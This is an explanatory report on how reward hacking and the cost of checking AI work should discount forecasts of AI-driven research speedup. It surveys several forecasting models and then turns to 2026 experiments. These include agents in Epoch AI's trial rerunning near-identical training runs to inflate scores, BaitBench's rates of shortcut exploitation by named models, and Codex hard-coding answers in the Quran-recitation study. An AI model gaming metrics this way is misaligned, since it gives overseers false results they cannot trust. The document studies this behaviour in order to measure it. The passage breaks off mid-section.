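# Metric gaming and checking costs as a discount on forecasts of AI research speedup

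## What is being forecast, and how could a false gain distort it?

Forecasts of AI progress estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as replacing an AI company's programmers or running its research without human help. Many of these forecasts assume a feedback loop in which AI systems help researchers build better AI systems, which then help more. Forecasters express this help as a multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI than without it. A higher or faster-growing multiplier makes the forecast dates earlier.

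The multiplier can be too high if it leaves out two losses. Some of the improvements AI systems find disappear when someone rechecks them, and people spend part of the time AI saves checking which ones are real. Here, *Goodhart discount* means the reduction in a forecast research speedup that accounts for both losses. It is not an established parameter of forecasting models.

### Software, compute and the work that AI now does

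An AI company can make a better model by using more compute, or processing power, for training, or by improving its software, which includes algorithms, training data and training procedures. Researchers usually measure software progress by how far the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability falls each year, according to an essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. For example, gpt-oss-20b does much better than the older GPT-3 on a standard multiple-choice test of knowledge, although both took the same amount of compute to train.

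Forecasters often multiply training compute by software efficiency to get *effective compute*. If a company doubles its training compute and its software becomes three times as efficient, its effective compute grows sixfold. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, defines the increase between two models as how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model with algorithms from the earlier model's time. The definition gives the team about three months to adapt to the larger amount.

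The essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives its writer's personal best guess, not the organisation's estimate, that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year, with an 80% credible interval from 2 to 50 times. Much of that growth may come from better data and from a few changes that help more in larger training runs, so some of what is counted as better software may be due to extra compute. Forecasters therefore have no precise baseline for measuring a speedup.

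Software research is the part of the process that AI systems have begun to share. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, divides this work between research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and interpret results, and research engineers, who write the code, keep experiments running and fix bugs. At that time AI seemed to help most with engineering, especially coding. Its share of the work has grown quickly since. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it was merging in May 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents (AI systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own) finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in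 October 2026, up from 23% in March. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure ability alone.

If AI systems took over the rest of the research as well, they could improve the software that makes them good researchers, and then improve it even faster, without additional compute. Forecasters call this a *software intelligence explosion*. The workshop participants disagreed about how likely it was. Some expected rapid progress towards a high degree of automation, while others expected a plateau much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not resolve the disagreement, because the two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

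### What "4x more productive" can mean

Anthropic published a staff survey with a median productivity figure of about 4x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt objects that such a figure could have several meanings, and he distinguishes four.

*Serial labor acceleration* is the factor by which staff without AI would have to work faster to match what they achieve with it. The faster pace applies to everything they do, including meetings, writing and thinking. At 4x, a company would be equally happy to keep its AI systems or have every technical employee do four hours of work in one. *Parallel labor acceleration* is the factor by which the number of staff would have to increase instead, with the same mix of skills and knowledge. *Current work acceleration* compares how long last week's work took with how long it would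 have taken without AI. A fourth measure is the share of the work that AI does, such as its share of lines of code.

A hypothetical company shows how much these can differ. Its researchers spend half of a 40-hour week on coding and half on everything else. After they start using AI agents, they divide their week the same way but produce eight times as much code in their 20 coding hours. The agents write 90% of the lines, and nothing else gets faster.

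| Measure | Question | Answer for the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Current work acceleration | How much longer would this week's work take without AI? | 4.5x |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times as many staff, without AI, would be as useful? | about 6x |
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster would the same staff have to work without AI? | about 2.8x |
| Share of work done by AI | How much of the code comes from AI? | 90% |

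Without AI, this week's code would take 160 hours instead of 20, and the other work would still take 20. The whole week's work would take 180 hours instead of 40, which implies a speedup of 4.5x. But the researchers would never have written all that code by hand. Much of it is worth having only because AI makes it quick to write, and extra code adds less when the amount of planning and interpretation stays the same. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, handles such cases with a standard economic formula that raises the increase in code output to the power of the share of time spent coding. The invented company produces 8 times as much code and spends half its time coding, so its speedup is 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8x. The formula assumes that each new line is as good as an old one.

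Extra staff are less useful than faster staff because they have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others, so the parallel figure is higher. The 6x in the table comes from assuming that doubling the headcount is as useful as a 1.5x speedup, a number chosen only for illustration.

The 90% figure does not imply a tenfold speedup, even though only a tenth of the coding seems to remain for people, because they still do the other half of the job and spend time directing the agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. That ratio is not a speedup either, since it measures how long agents run, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such metrics.

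*Uplift* is the general word for the factor by which AI assistance raises workers' output, and it means little unless the kind of uplift is specified. Even the serial measure is somewhat imprecise. Greenblatt proposed an earlier version of it in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, where the comparison is with staff who have only the AI systems publicly available in January 2023. A commenter pointed out that companies train reasoning models with the help of other AI systems, which generate data and grade answers, and that staff without those systems might be unable to do the same work at any speed. Greenblatt replied that the measure covers only work that employees might otherwise do or would typically do, and admitted that this makes the definition less precise.

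Even a correctly measured serial labor acceleration is larger than the resulting speedup in AI progress, partly because experiments need compute, and faster staff do not increase its supply. Greenblatt, at Redwood Research, guesses that labor counts for slightly more than half of the input to AI research (an exponent of 0.55, with 0.45 for compute). He also guesses that a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers do not affect. Under these guesses, a serial labor acceleration of 4x makes AI research about 2.15x faster and overall AI progress about 1.75x faster.

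That last number is the *progress multiplier*, the factor by which AI progress as a whole speeds up. For the invented company, the same assumptions turn 2.8x into about 1.8x for research and 1.5x for progress. The exponents are uncertain. Greenblatt also finds 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor, which would put the research speedup from 4x between about 1.5x and 2.6x. By contrast, AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario of very fast AI development, uses "AI R&D progress multiplier" for algorithmic progress alone, excluding the growth of training compute.

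### Goodhart's law and false gains

Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A school that teaches only what the exam covers will raise its pupils' exam results more than their knowledge. AI research is exposed to this problem because so much of it consists of improving a number, such as a benchmark score or training time. A search for changes that improve the number will find some that make the model better and others that exploit how the number is measured. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on a metric or grader without doing what its designers wanted to measure.

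A *false gain* is a measured improvement that disappears on fresh data, on replication or in real use. Reward hacking, luck and overfitting (where a method suits the quirks of one test) all produce false gains.

In practice these causes are hard to separate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI gave each of two AI models 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and asked for a new training technique. Both models struggled, then reran near-identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look better. Their transcripts showed that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye call the behaviour likely reward hacking, but leave open how much of it came from intentional cheating and how much from confusion.

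An agent can report a false gain without intending to. Suppose an agent looking for ways to train a model more efficiently tries twenty near-identical versions of a change that is really worth 1%. Results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of twenty such runs is, on average, almost 1.9 points above the true value, so an honest agent that reports its best result without testing it again will, on average, report a gain of close to 3%.

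### Three routes into a forecast

Suppose the company believes the report and adopts the change. It records a 3% gain in training efficiency, but the real gain is 1%. One such error is trivial, but efficiency gains multiply. After 24 such changes, the company's records show training that is twice as efficient as before, while the real improvement is 27%. The agent worked as fast as claimed, but its output was worth less than reported, so a forecaster who treats reported gains as research output will set the multiplier too high.

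The company can protect itself by testing the result again, but this takes human time, AI time and compute, which are the *checking costs*. If it already knows the performance of the old recipe well, four fresh runs of the new one reduce the uncertainty to half a percentage point. That is enough to show that 3% is wrong, but barely enough to show that the remaining 1% is more than zero. A firm answer might take sixteen runs, nearly as many as the agent used in its search. Confirming a small real gain therefore takes many runs, each of which takes experiment compute away from other work.

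Somebody also has to read the agent's code and logs. If the agent saved a researcher ten hours and the check takes four, the net saving is six. Owen and Bye concluded from their trial that a human would need to check all of the AI's research carefully, which undercuts the value of using it. Anthropic has had a similar problem in its engineering, where human code review has become a new bottleneck. The company cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole.

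The more time a company spends checking results, the fewer false gains it adopts. A forecaster who subtracts both the full loss from unchecked false gains and the full time needed to check everything therefore counts some of the loss twice.

A false gain can also mislead the forecaster. People outside the companies see little of the research, so they calibrate their models on public evidence. This includes estimates of software progress, benchmark scores, and the *time horizon* of AI systems, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Suppose that the 3% came from a public benchmark, and that the company released the version with the best score. The new model then looks 3% more efficient to outsiders as well. A forecaster who fits a trend to many such releases will overestimate the rate of progress and project it forward. An essay in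 Epoch AI's newsletter notes that companies can tune models to benchmarks in ways that do not carry over to real use, which would make estimates of software progress too high, including some that the essay's writer helped to produce. The writer guesses that the correction is modest, because models do generalise to some extent, but has no figure for it. Even if the researchers lost no time, the forecast can be wrong because the forecaster has misjudged how capable today's systems are and how fast they got there.

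A discount can lower today's speedup, its growth rate or its ceiling. If a third of every reported gain is real, as in the example, and that share stays constant, the speedup is smaller than it looks but can still grow at the same rate. The growth rate falls if agents get better at exploiting metrics as they become more capable, or if their work becomes harder to check. The speedup has a ceiling if some checking always needs a person. If that checking takes a tenth as long as the original work did and never gets faster, researchers can work at most ten times as fast, however good the agents become.

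## How do forecasting models turn AI help into faster progress?

Five public models convert AI help into faster research progress. Some start from guesses about how useful AI will be at a future milestone, and others from estimates of how useful it is now. None has a named parameter for reward hacking or for the effort of checking results. A forecaster who wants to account for either has to adjust a parameter meant for something else, and the effect on the forecast depends on which parameter they choose.

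### Years of human research, divided by a multiplier

In the April 2025 takeoff forecast that accompanied AI 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland estimated how long it would take to get from fully automated coding to superintelligence. They have since replaced that forecast with a more detailed model, but the original's arithmetic is the easiest to follow.

The forecasters defined four milestones. A superhuman coder matches the best human coder on any coding task in AI research, and is fast and cheap enough to run in many copies. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard across all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better at AI research than the best human, and an artificial superintelligence is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

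For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland first asked how long human researchers would need to cross it without AI help or additional compute. They then estimated how many times faster algorithmic progress would go with the AI systems at each end of the gap, and ran a simulation in which this multiplier rises from the first value to the second.

| Gap | Human-only time (median) | Multiplier | Time with AI (median) |
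|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5x to 25x | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25x to 250x | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250x to 2,000x | 0.16 years |

At a constant 25x, the 19 years in the middle row would take nine months, and at a constant 250x they would take four weeks. If the multiplier rises by the same percentage with each human-year of research completed, a hand calculation gives 0.3 years, which matches the simulation. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for all three gaps together was about one year. Their 80% interval for the human-only time in the last row ran from 2.4 years to a million years.

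The multipliers rest mostly on judgment. For the 5x, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times faster, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments and discuss the results. They then listed what a company could do with coding that fast. It could concentrate its compute on the most urgent project (a speedup of 1.5 to 3x), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2x), waste less compute (1.2 to 2x) and design more elaborate experiments (1.1 to 1.5x). They also included one loss, a factor of 0.8 to 1, because copies of the same AI system share blind spots. Multiplying these factors gave 5.8x, which they lowered to 5x.

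The same method gave 417x for the superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought too high. They relied instead on small surveys of researchers, which pointed to about 25x. One of these estimates starts with staff who work 30 times as fast and so have only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour they work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that this would cut the speedup from 30x to about 7x. They then raised the estimate to account for more and better researchers, and lowered it for shared blind spots.

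Checking appears in these multipliers only as a benefit. Part of the saving from "less waste" comes from AI coders that test each experiment for bugs before it runs and stop it early if something goes wrong. That is reasonable if AI checks are reliable and use few resources, but the forecast doesn't account for checks that need people, or for false results that pass every check. A Goodhart discount would fit best as another factor below 1, next to the one for shared blind spots. The two factors would overlap, because copies of one model may miss each other's mistakes.

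Kokotajlo and Lifland recognised that research is harder to evaluate than code. They treated this as an obstacle to training a superhuman AI researcher, so the difficulty lengthens the human-only time in the first row but does not change the multiplier.

### Coding, research taste and experiment compute

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025) introduced the replacement, called the AI Futures Model. It starts earlier, while people still do much of the coding. In its three stages, AI systems take over coding, then research taste, and finally improve themselves without human researchers. *Research taste* means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The first stage ends at the *Automated Coder* milestone, when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding systems.

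The model repeats six steps:

1. **Automation.** The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.
2. **Coding labor.** The model adds human and AI labor on each task and combines the tasks so that slow ones hold back the rest. It then raises the total to a power of about 0.5, because extra workers help less than faster workers. Four times as much coding labor therefore counts as a doubling of speed.
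3. **Experiments.** Coding labor *L* and experiment compute *K* together determine how many experiments the company can run: X = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ). The developers set ρ at about −0.155, which makes each input somewhat less useful when the other is scarce. *K* already includes diminishing returns, since it is the amount of compute raised to a power of about 0.65.
4. **Research effort.** The model multiplies experiments by research taste: R = T × X.
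5. **Software.** Research effort improves software efficiency *S* at the rate S′ = R × S^(1 − β).
6. **Effective compute.** The model multiplies *S* by training compute and returns to the first step.

The parameter β describes how much harder improvements become to find. Dividing the fifth equation by *S* gives a growth rate of R / S^β. If β is 0.5 and software has become four times as efficient, the company needs twice as much research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

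Research taste matters most in the later stages, when coding is no longer scarce but experiment compute still is. The December version sets the median company researcher's taste at 1x and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at about 3.7x. AI taste grows with effective compute, and AI systems replace the researchers they surpass. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of research, progress keeps accelerating without better coding or more compute. This happened in 38% of simulations with Lifland's parameters.

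The losses could enter this loop at several points. Human review of AI-written code reduces coding labor, and repeated runs use up experiment compute. False gains fit best under research taste, because a researcher who believes false results learns the wrong lessons from experiments. However, the developers set the scale of taste by asking how much better top researchers are than median ones, which doesn't measure how often AI agents report false results. They also considered modelling how people delegate work to coding agents and review the results, but had no finished version when they launched the model.

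With Lifland's parameters, the December model forecast the Automated Coder for late 2030. Lifland's own median was later, in mid-2032, mainly because he allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. The allowance for unknown mistakes may already cover part of a Goodhart discount, so applying both in full could count the same error twice.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

The December model used time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. This was a weak point, because nobody knows how long a time horizon AI needs to replace a company's programmers. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind both models, added two other ways to locate the milestone. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates *coding uplift*, the speedup that AI gives software engineers at those companies. The group gives coding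 uplift the most weight.

They also published a simple version with three parameters. It assumes that uplift minus 1, which is the part of the speedup due to AI, doubles at regular intervals:

months until the Automated Coder = d × log₂[(U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1)]

Here U₀ is coding uplift today, *d* is the doubling time in months, and U₁ is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives. Kokotajlo's median inputs are 2x, 5 months and 20x, so uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028. This is close to the forecast in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

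Estimates of today's uplift range from 1.04x to 4x. A METR study found uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, and Kokotajlo takes the bottom of that range as roughly the lowest plausible value. METR considers these results too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4x figure comes from Anthropic's staff survey. Kokotajlo also considered a private estimate by Greenblatt, who put the uplift for all AI research labor at 1.7x.

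The doubling time depends even more on Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling about every two months. The project lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the 4x figure, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought the growth was slower. He expects staff overestimate their uplift, but argues this distorts the doubling time only if the bias has grown. The surveys are also not fully comparable, because the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

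A constant discount would lower U₀, and a discount that grows as agents become more capable would lengthen *d*. The formula has no ceiling, so it cannot represent human checking that never gets faster. If such checking kept coding uplift below 20x, the trend would never reach Kokotajlo's threshold.

The project comes closest to addressing the issue explicitly in a remark by one of its forecasters, who thinks that "epistemics and alignment" could become the bottleneck for the Automated Coder. The forecaster argues that problems in these areas have already reduced uplift, so the measured trend should include them. But the trend could slow later if epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical ability, and technical ability is of little use without them. The remark has no parameter attached to it.

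In the full model, unlike in the formula, uplift minus 1 doubles faster as the Automated Coder approaches, and the median uplift when it arrives is 32x. The project expects the true value to be lower, because a company may use AI for tasks on which it is less efficient than people.

For the revenue method, the forecasters fit annual revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. Revenue is harder to inflate than a benchmark score because customers can stop paying for a model that disappoints them. But revenue also depends on profit margins and how much compute companies use to serve customers.

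The three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident, but they are not fully independent. The same person chose the inputs for all three, and the project acknowledges a possible unconscious bias towards confirming existing views. Today's coding uplift also helps set the automation curve in every version, so an inflated uplift estimate would affect the model even when time horizon or revenue determines the milestone.

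### Amdahl's law and the share of work left to people

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note by Thomas Kwa, offers an alternative to the AI Futures Model with eight parameters instead of 33. Kwa wanted a model that was easier to understand and did not depend on time horizon. In the AI Futures Model, a single assumption about how quickly time horizons grow could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

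The simpler model relies on *Amdahl's law*. If a share *f* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes this many times faster:

1 / [(1 − f) + f / s]

When the automated part takes almost no time, the speedup is close to 1 / (1 − f), where f is the share of the work automated. Automating half the work doubles the speed, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred, so the last few percent have a large effect. Kwa assumes that people move to the tasks AI cannot do and that these tasks always limit the overall speed.

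Two equations describe the rest:

S′ = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / [1 + (E₅₀ / (C × S))^v]

In the first equation, human labor *L*, multiplied by the speedup from Amdahl's law, combines with compute *C* to improve software efficiency *S*. The second equation is the logistic curve for the automated share. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI can do half of AI research and development, and *v* determines how quickly automation spreads after that.

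| Input | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Automated share *f* in January 2026 | 25% to 50%, an uplift of 1.33x to 2x |
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Slowness of automation, 1/*v* | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labor's share of research input, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns to labor and compute, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Rising difficulty of software improvements, β | 0.3 to 1 |
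| Human labor *L* | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute *C* | Grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then more slowly |

Kwa calls these values educated guesses. A rough calculation using the middle of the ranges shows why the forecast lands in the early 2030s. Going from 37.5% to 99% automation requires about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. At the starting growth rates, software and compute together raise effective compute 13-fold a year, so the increase takes a little under six years from January 2026. In the full simulation, automation speeds up software progress, while slower compute growth and harder problems hold it back. The median date for 99% automation is 2032. By 2035, most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output.

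Automating a fraction f of research work multiplies effective labor by 1 / (1 − f), so 99% automation amounts to a hundredfold increase in labor. With a labor exponent α of about 0.21, that increase raises research output only 2.6 times if compute stays the same. The exponent is low partly because 1 / (1 − f) measures parallel uplift, which is like adding researchers, rather than serial uplift, which is like making each researcher faster.

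Checking costs would enter through *f*. If an agent does a task but a person spends a tenth of the original time checking it, a tenth of the task remains human work. This matters little when few tasks are automated but a great deal near full automation. If every automated task needed that much checking, 99% automation would make labor only about nine times as productive, instead of a hundred times. False gains would enter as a factor below 1 on S′, or as a lower estimate of current software growth.

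The date is most sensitive to β and *v*. Labor's share hardly affects it because labor and compute both grow so fast. A discount that slows the spread of automation would therefore matter more than one that slightly reduces the value of labor today. Kwa suggests that the estimate of *v* could be corrected for the difference between time horizons on benchmarks and in real work, but the model does not include this correction.

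### From faster staff to faster progress

Greenblatt's conversion at Redwood Research does not forecast a date. It estimates how much faster AI progress goes for a given serial labor acceleration:

research speed = labor acceleration^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

progress multiplier = 2/3 × research speed + 1/3

All quantities are relative to a company without AI assistance. The exponents on staff speed and experiment compute add up to 1, so a company with staff four times as fast and four times as much experiment compute would do research four times as fast. If only the staff speed up, research speed is 4 to the power of 0.55, or about 2.15x. Software research accounts for two thirds of overall progress, so it contributes 1.43. Larger training runs account for the other third, which doesn't change, so the total is about 1.75x.

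The conversion turns large differences in uplift into smaller differences in the rate of progress. Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic's serial labor acceleration was about 1.55x, far below 4x. By the same formula, that makes progress about 1.2x faster. Doubling the rate of progress would take a labor acceleration of about 5.3x, or around 8x according to Greenblatt's reading of the AI Futures Model. He trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30x.

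Different losses also need different treatment because the formula applies exponents to labor and compute but not to research output. If checking reduces labor acceleration by 10%, progress slows by less than 6%. If repeated runs take 10% of experiment compute, progress slows by less than 5%. But if 10% of research output is false, progress slows by the full 10%.

Uplift also affects Greenblatt's forecasts as evidence of how capable AI systems already are. If he came to believe the 4x figure, his median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. Almost all of that change would come from raising his estimate of current capabilities, and little from expecting faster progress. A discount on measured uplift could therefore change his forecast considerably even if its direct effect on research speed were small.

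Kwa applied the formula to an estimate of researcher uplift based on Anthropic's code output. The estimate doesn't allow for false results, but Kwa did consider the possibility that AI-written code is longer than human code. METR's early-2025 trial with open-source developers suggested that AI might lead people to write 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, with a wide margin of error. Adjusting for this would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase in code to 4.4x. In a version where AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, researcher uplift would fall from 2.33–2.66x to 1.84–2.08x. A false-gain discount could work the same way, by reducing the amount of useful code before it is converted into researcher uplift.

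### Returns to software research

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find, as well as on the speedup at any one moment. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines this for a company whose AI systems do all the software research on a fixed amount of hardware. The paper summarises the answer in one parameter, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Software has doubled when the same hardware can do twice as much AI research work.

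Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling is faster. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. The threshold is four papers, where every doubling takes two months and *r* equals 1.

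Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 37% less time when *r* is 3 and 35% more when *r* is 0.7. Progress can still be very fast for a while without an intelligence explosion. With *r* at 0.7, a company that starts with one doubling a month would improve its software about thirtyfold within a year.

The parameter β in the AI Futures Model and in Kwa's model is inversely related to *r*. If *r* counts the research effort in those equations, it equals 1/β, so Kwa's range for β corresponds to an *r* between 1 and about 3.3. Even at these values, Kwa's model does not produce an explosion, because better software raises research effort only through the automated share.

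To estimate *r*, Forethought compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. These figures leave out new capabilities and some improvements made after training, so Forethought raised its guess for AI software to between 1 and 4. It then lowered that range to about 0.5 to 2, because past researchers had more hardware to experiment with every year and the imagined company would not.

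The final range includes both acceleration and slowdown, so even a modest error could change the conclusion. If benchmark tuning has inflated the measured growth of software efficiency, the historical estimate of *r* is too high. Losses in future AI research would reduce the work that each AI researcher contributes. Forethought's model has no term for either effect. Like the AI 2027 forecast, it treats checking as an advantage of abundant AI labor, which can remove bugs and design flaws before an experiment uses scarce compute.

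*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a newer family of simple models to study a similar question, how much an increase in one generation's capabilities raises those of the next. METR (2026), two of whose researchers co-wrote the paper, lists several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, compute or experiments, and AI abilities that are useful only for research and development. The list does not include false results or checking costs. METR describes the paper's calibration as very loose and says the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve. A Goodhart discount would apply to this same link.

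### The five models compared

| Model | Uplift input | Calibration data | Where losses would enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | Progress multipliers of 5x, 25x, 250x and 2,000x at four milestones | Judgment and small surveys of researchers | Another factor below 1 in each multiplier |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 version by the AI Futures Project | Coding uplift of 2x, doubling time of 5 months and 20x at the Automated Coder (Kokotajlo's medians for the simple version) | Staff surveys, METR's uplift study, revenue and time horizons | Today's uplift or its doubling time; in the full model, also research taste and experiment compute |
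| Kwa's eight-parameter model at METR | Automated share of 25% to 50%, equal to a parallel uplift of 1.33x to 2x | Educated guesses, informed by other models | Checking in the automated share *f* and its growth; false gains in software growth S′ |
| Greenblatt's conversion at Redwood Research | Serial labor acceleration, with 4x as the worked example | Greenblatt's guesses for the exponents and for software's share of progress | Checking time in labor, repeated runs in compute, false gains in research output |
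| Forethought's model of a software intelligence explosion | No uplift figure; AI does all the research | Past software efficiency and numbers of researchers | Measured software growth behind *r*, and the productivity of AI researchers |

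## How often do automated research agents report gains that are not real?

Adding a Goodhart discount to any of these models requires estimating how many reported gains are false. Most of the evidence comes from 2026 experiments in which researchers gave AI agents a score to improve and then examined what the agents had done. Average rates range from about 3% to more than 80%, depending mainly on the task.

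### Optional shortcuts in BaitBench

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) contains three small machine-learning tasks with a shortcut in the data. The shortcut raises the score on a public test set but fails on a *held-out test*, which the agent never sees. Agents are free to ignore the shortcut.

In the first task, the agent predicts a number for each row of a table. Every row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and rows from the same entity share a hidden offset that the agent cannot predict from the other columns. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up an entity's answers instead of predicting them. The held-out test contains only new entities.

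A rough calculation shows how misleading the public score can be. By design, 40% of the variance in the answers comes from patterns an honest model can learn, 40% from the offsets and 20% from noise, so an honest model has a typical error of about 0.77 standard deviations. Averaging an entity's four training rows cuts the public error to about 0.5, which looks like a 35% improvement. On new entities, a solution that only looks up answers does no better than guessing the average, and its error is about 29% larger than the honest model's.

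The second task's training data includes near-copies of each public test row, with the same answers. The third task assigns labels by coin flip, so no legitimate method can average more than 50% accuracy. An agent can score higher on the public test only by fitting that test's particular labels.

Seven agents each made 180 attempts. In half of the attempts, the instructions warned against relying on duplicates, overlapping entities and similar shortcuts. Two AI models judged whether each final solution amounted to reward hacking.

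| Model | Without the warning | With the warning | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% | 20.8% |
| All models | 60.2% | 54.0% | 57.1% |

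Kimi's rate is low partly because it recorded no experiments in 99 of 178 runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%. The warning made a large difference only for GPT-5.4. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it did not help.

On the coin-flip task, the median hacked run's accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the held-out test than on the public one, compared with half a point lower in other runs. On the two prediction tasks, the median increase in error was 1.005 for hacked runs and 0.012 for the rest. The judges had seen the held-out scores, so these gaps do not independently prove them right. A third AI judge, from a different model family than any of the agents, put the overall hacking rate at 59.5%.

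These rates include unintended false gains as well as cheating, because the judges were told to count a solution whether it used the shortcut on purpose or ordinary optimisation had overfitted it to the public test. In most runs that both judges called hacked, the agent's notes showed some awareness of a problem, if only a general remark about overfitting. The agent questioned the method's validity outright in only 17% of them. The warning made such admissions more common, even when the agent still submitted a hacked solution. Someone who read the notes would therefore catch some of the false gains, but far from all.

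The tasks are also simpler than AI research, and the rate varied widely between them, from 82.5% for overlapping entities and 72.5% for near-copies to 16.3% for coin flips. Prasad and colleagues had first tried a more realistic project, in which agents improve the training of a small language model. Five agents showed no clear cheating, even under pressure to produce strong results for a funding demonstration. In another pilot, agents had to raise a small model's score on a coding benchmark without the usual rules against specific cheats, and they cheated in four of five runs. These pilots were small, but they suggest that 57% is a poor estimate of the rate in research generally. Prasad and colleagues attribute the lack of clear cheating in the first pilot to its clearer instructions and stricter experimental procedure. That pilot also left agents plenty of legitimate changes to try.

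### Real gains with a false part

In practical work, a single result can be partly real, unlike in BaitBench, where a solution either uses the shortcut or does not. Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026), in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, studied this in an app that helps people memorise the Quran. The app needs a program that uses an automatic transcript to identify which verses someone has recited and where each one begins. The program should also reject recordings that are not recitation. The score is the sum of the error rates on these three tasks. A program that does nothing scores 2.0, and a perfect one scores close to 0.

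Two coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex running GPT-5.5, worked on this in an *autoresearch* loop, in which an agent changes a program, measures the result and keeps the change if the score improves. Each agent made three runs. Every run started from the same blank program and had a limit of one hour or 30 experiments, whichever came first.

In the first study, the agents optimised the program on the same 258 recordings used to score it, and the failure report showed them the correct answers. Codex averaged 0.0071 and Claude Code 0.0783, so Codex seemed to make about a tenth as many errors. Both had found the same basic algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments and declined to write special cases for individual recordings. At that point Codex was only moderately ahead. Codex then memorised answers, and its final programs contained 19, 39 and 41 hard-coded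 verse numbers, though these counts may include a few legitimate constants. Claude Code's programs contained none.

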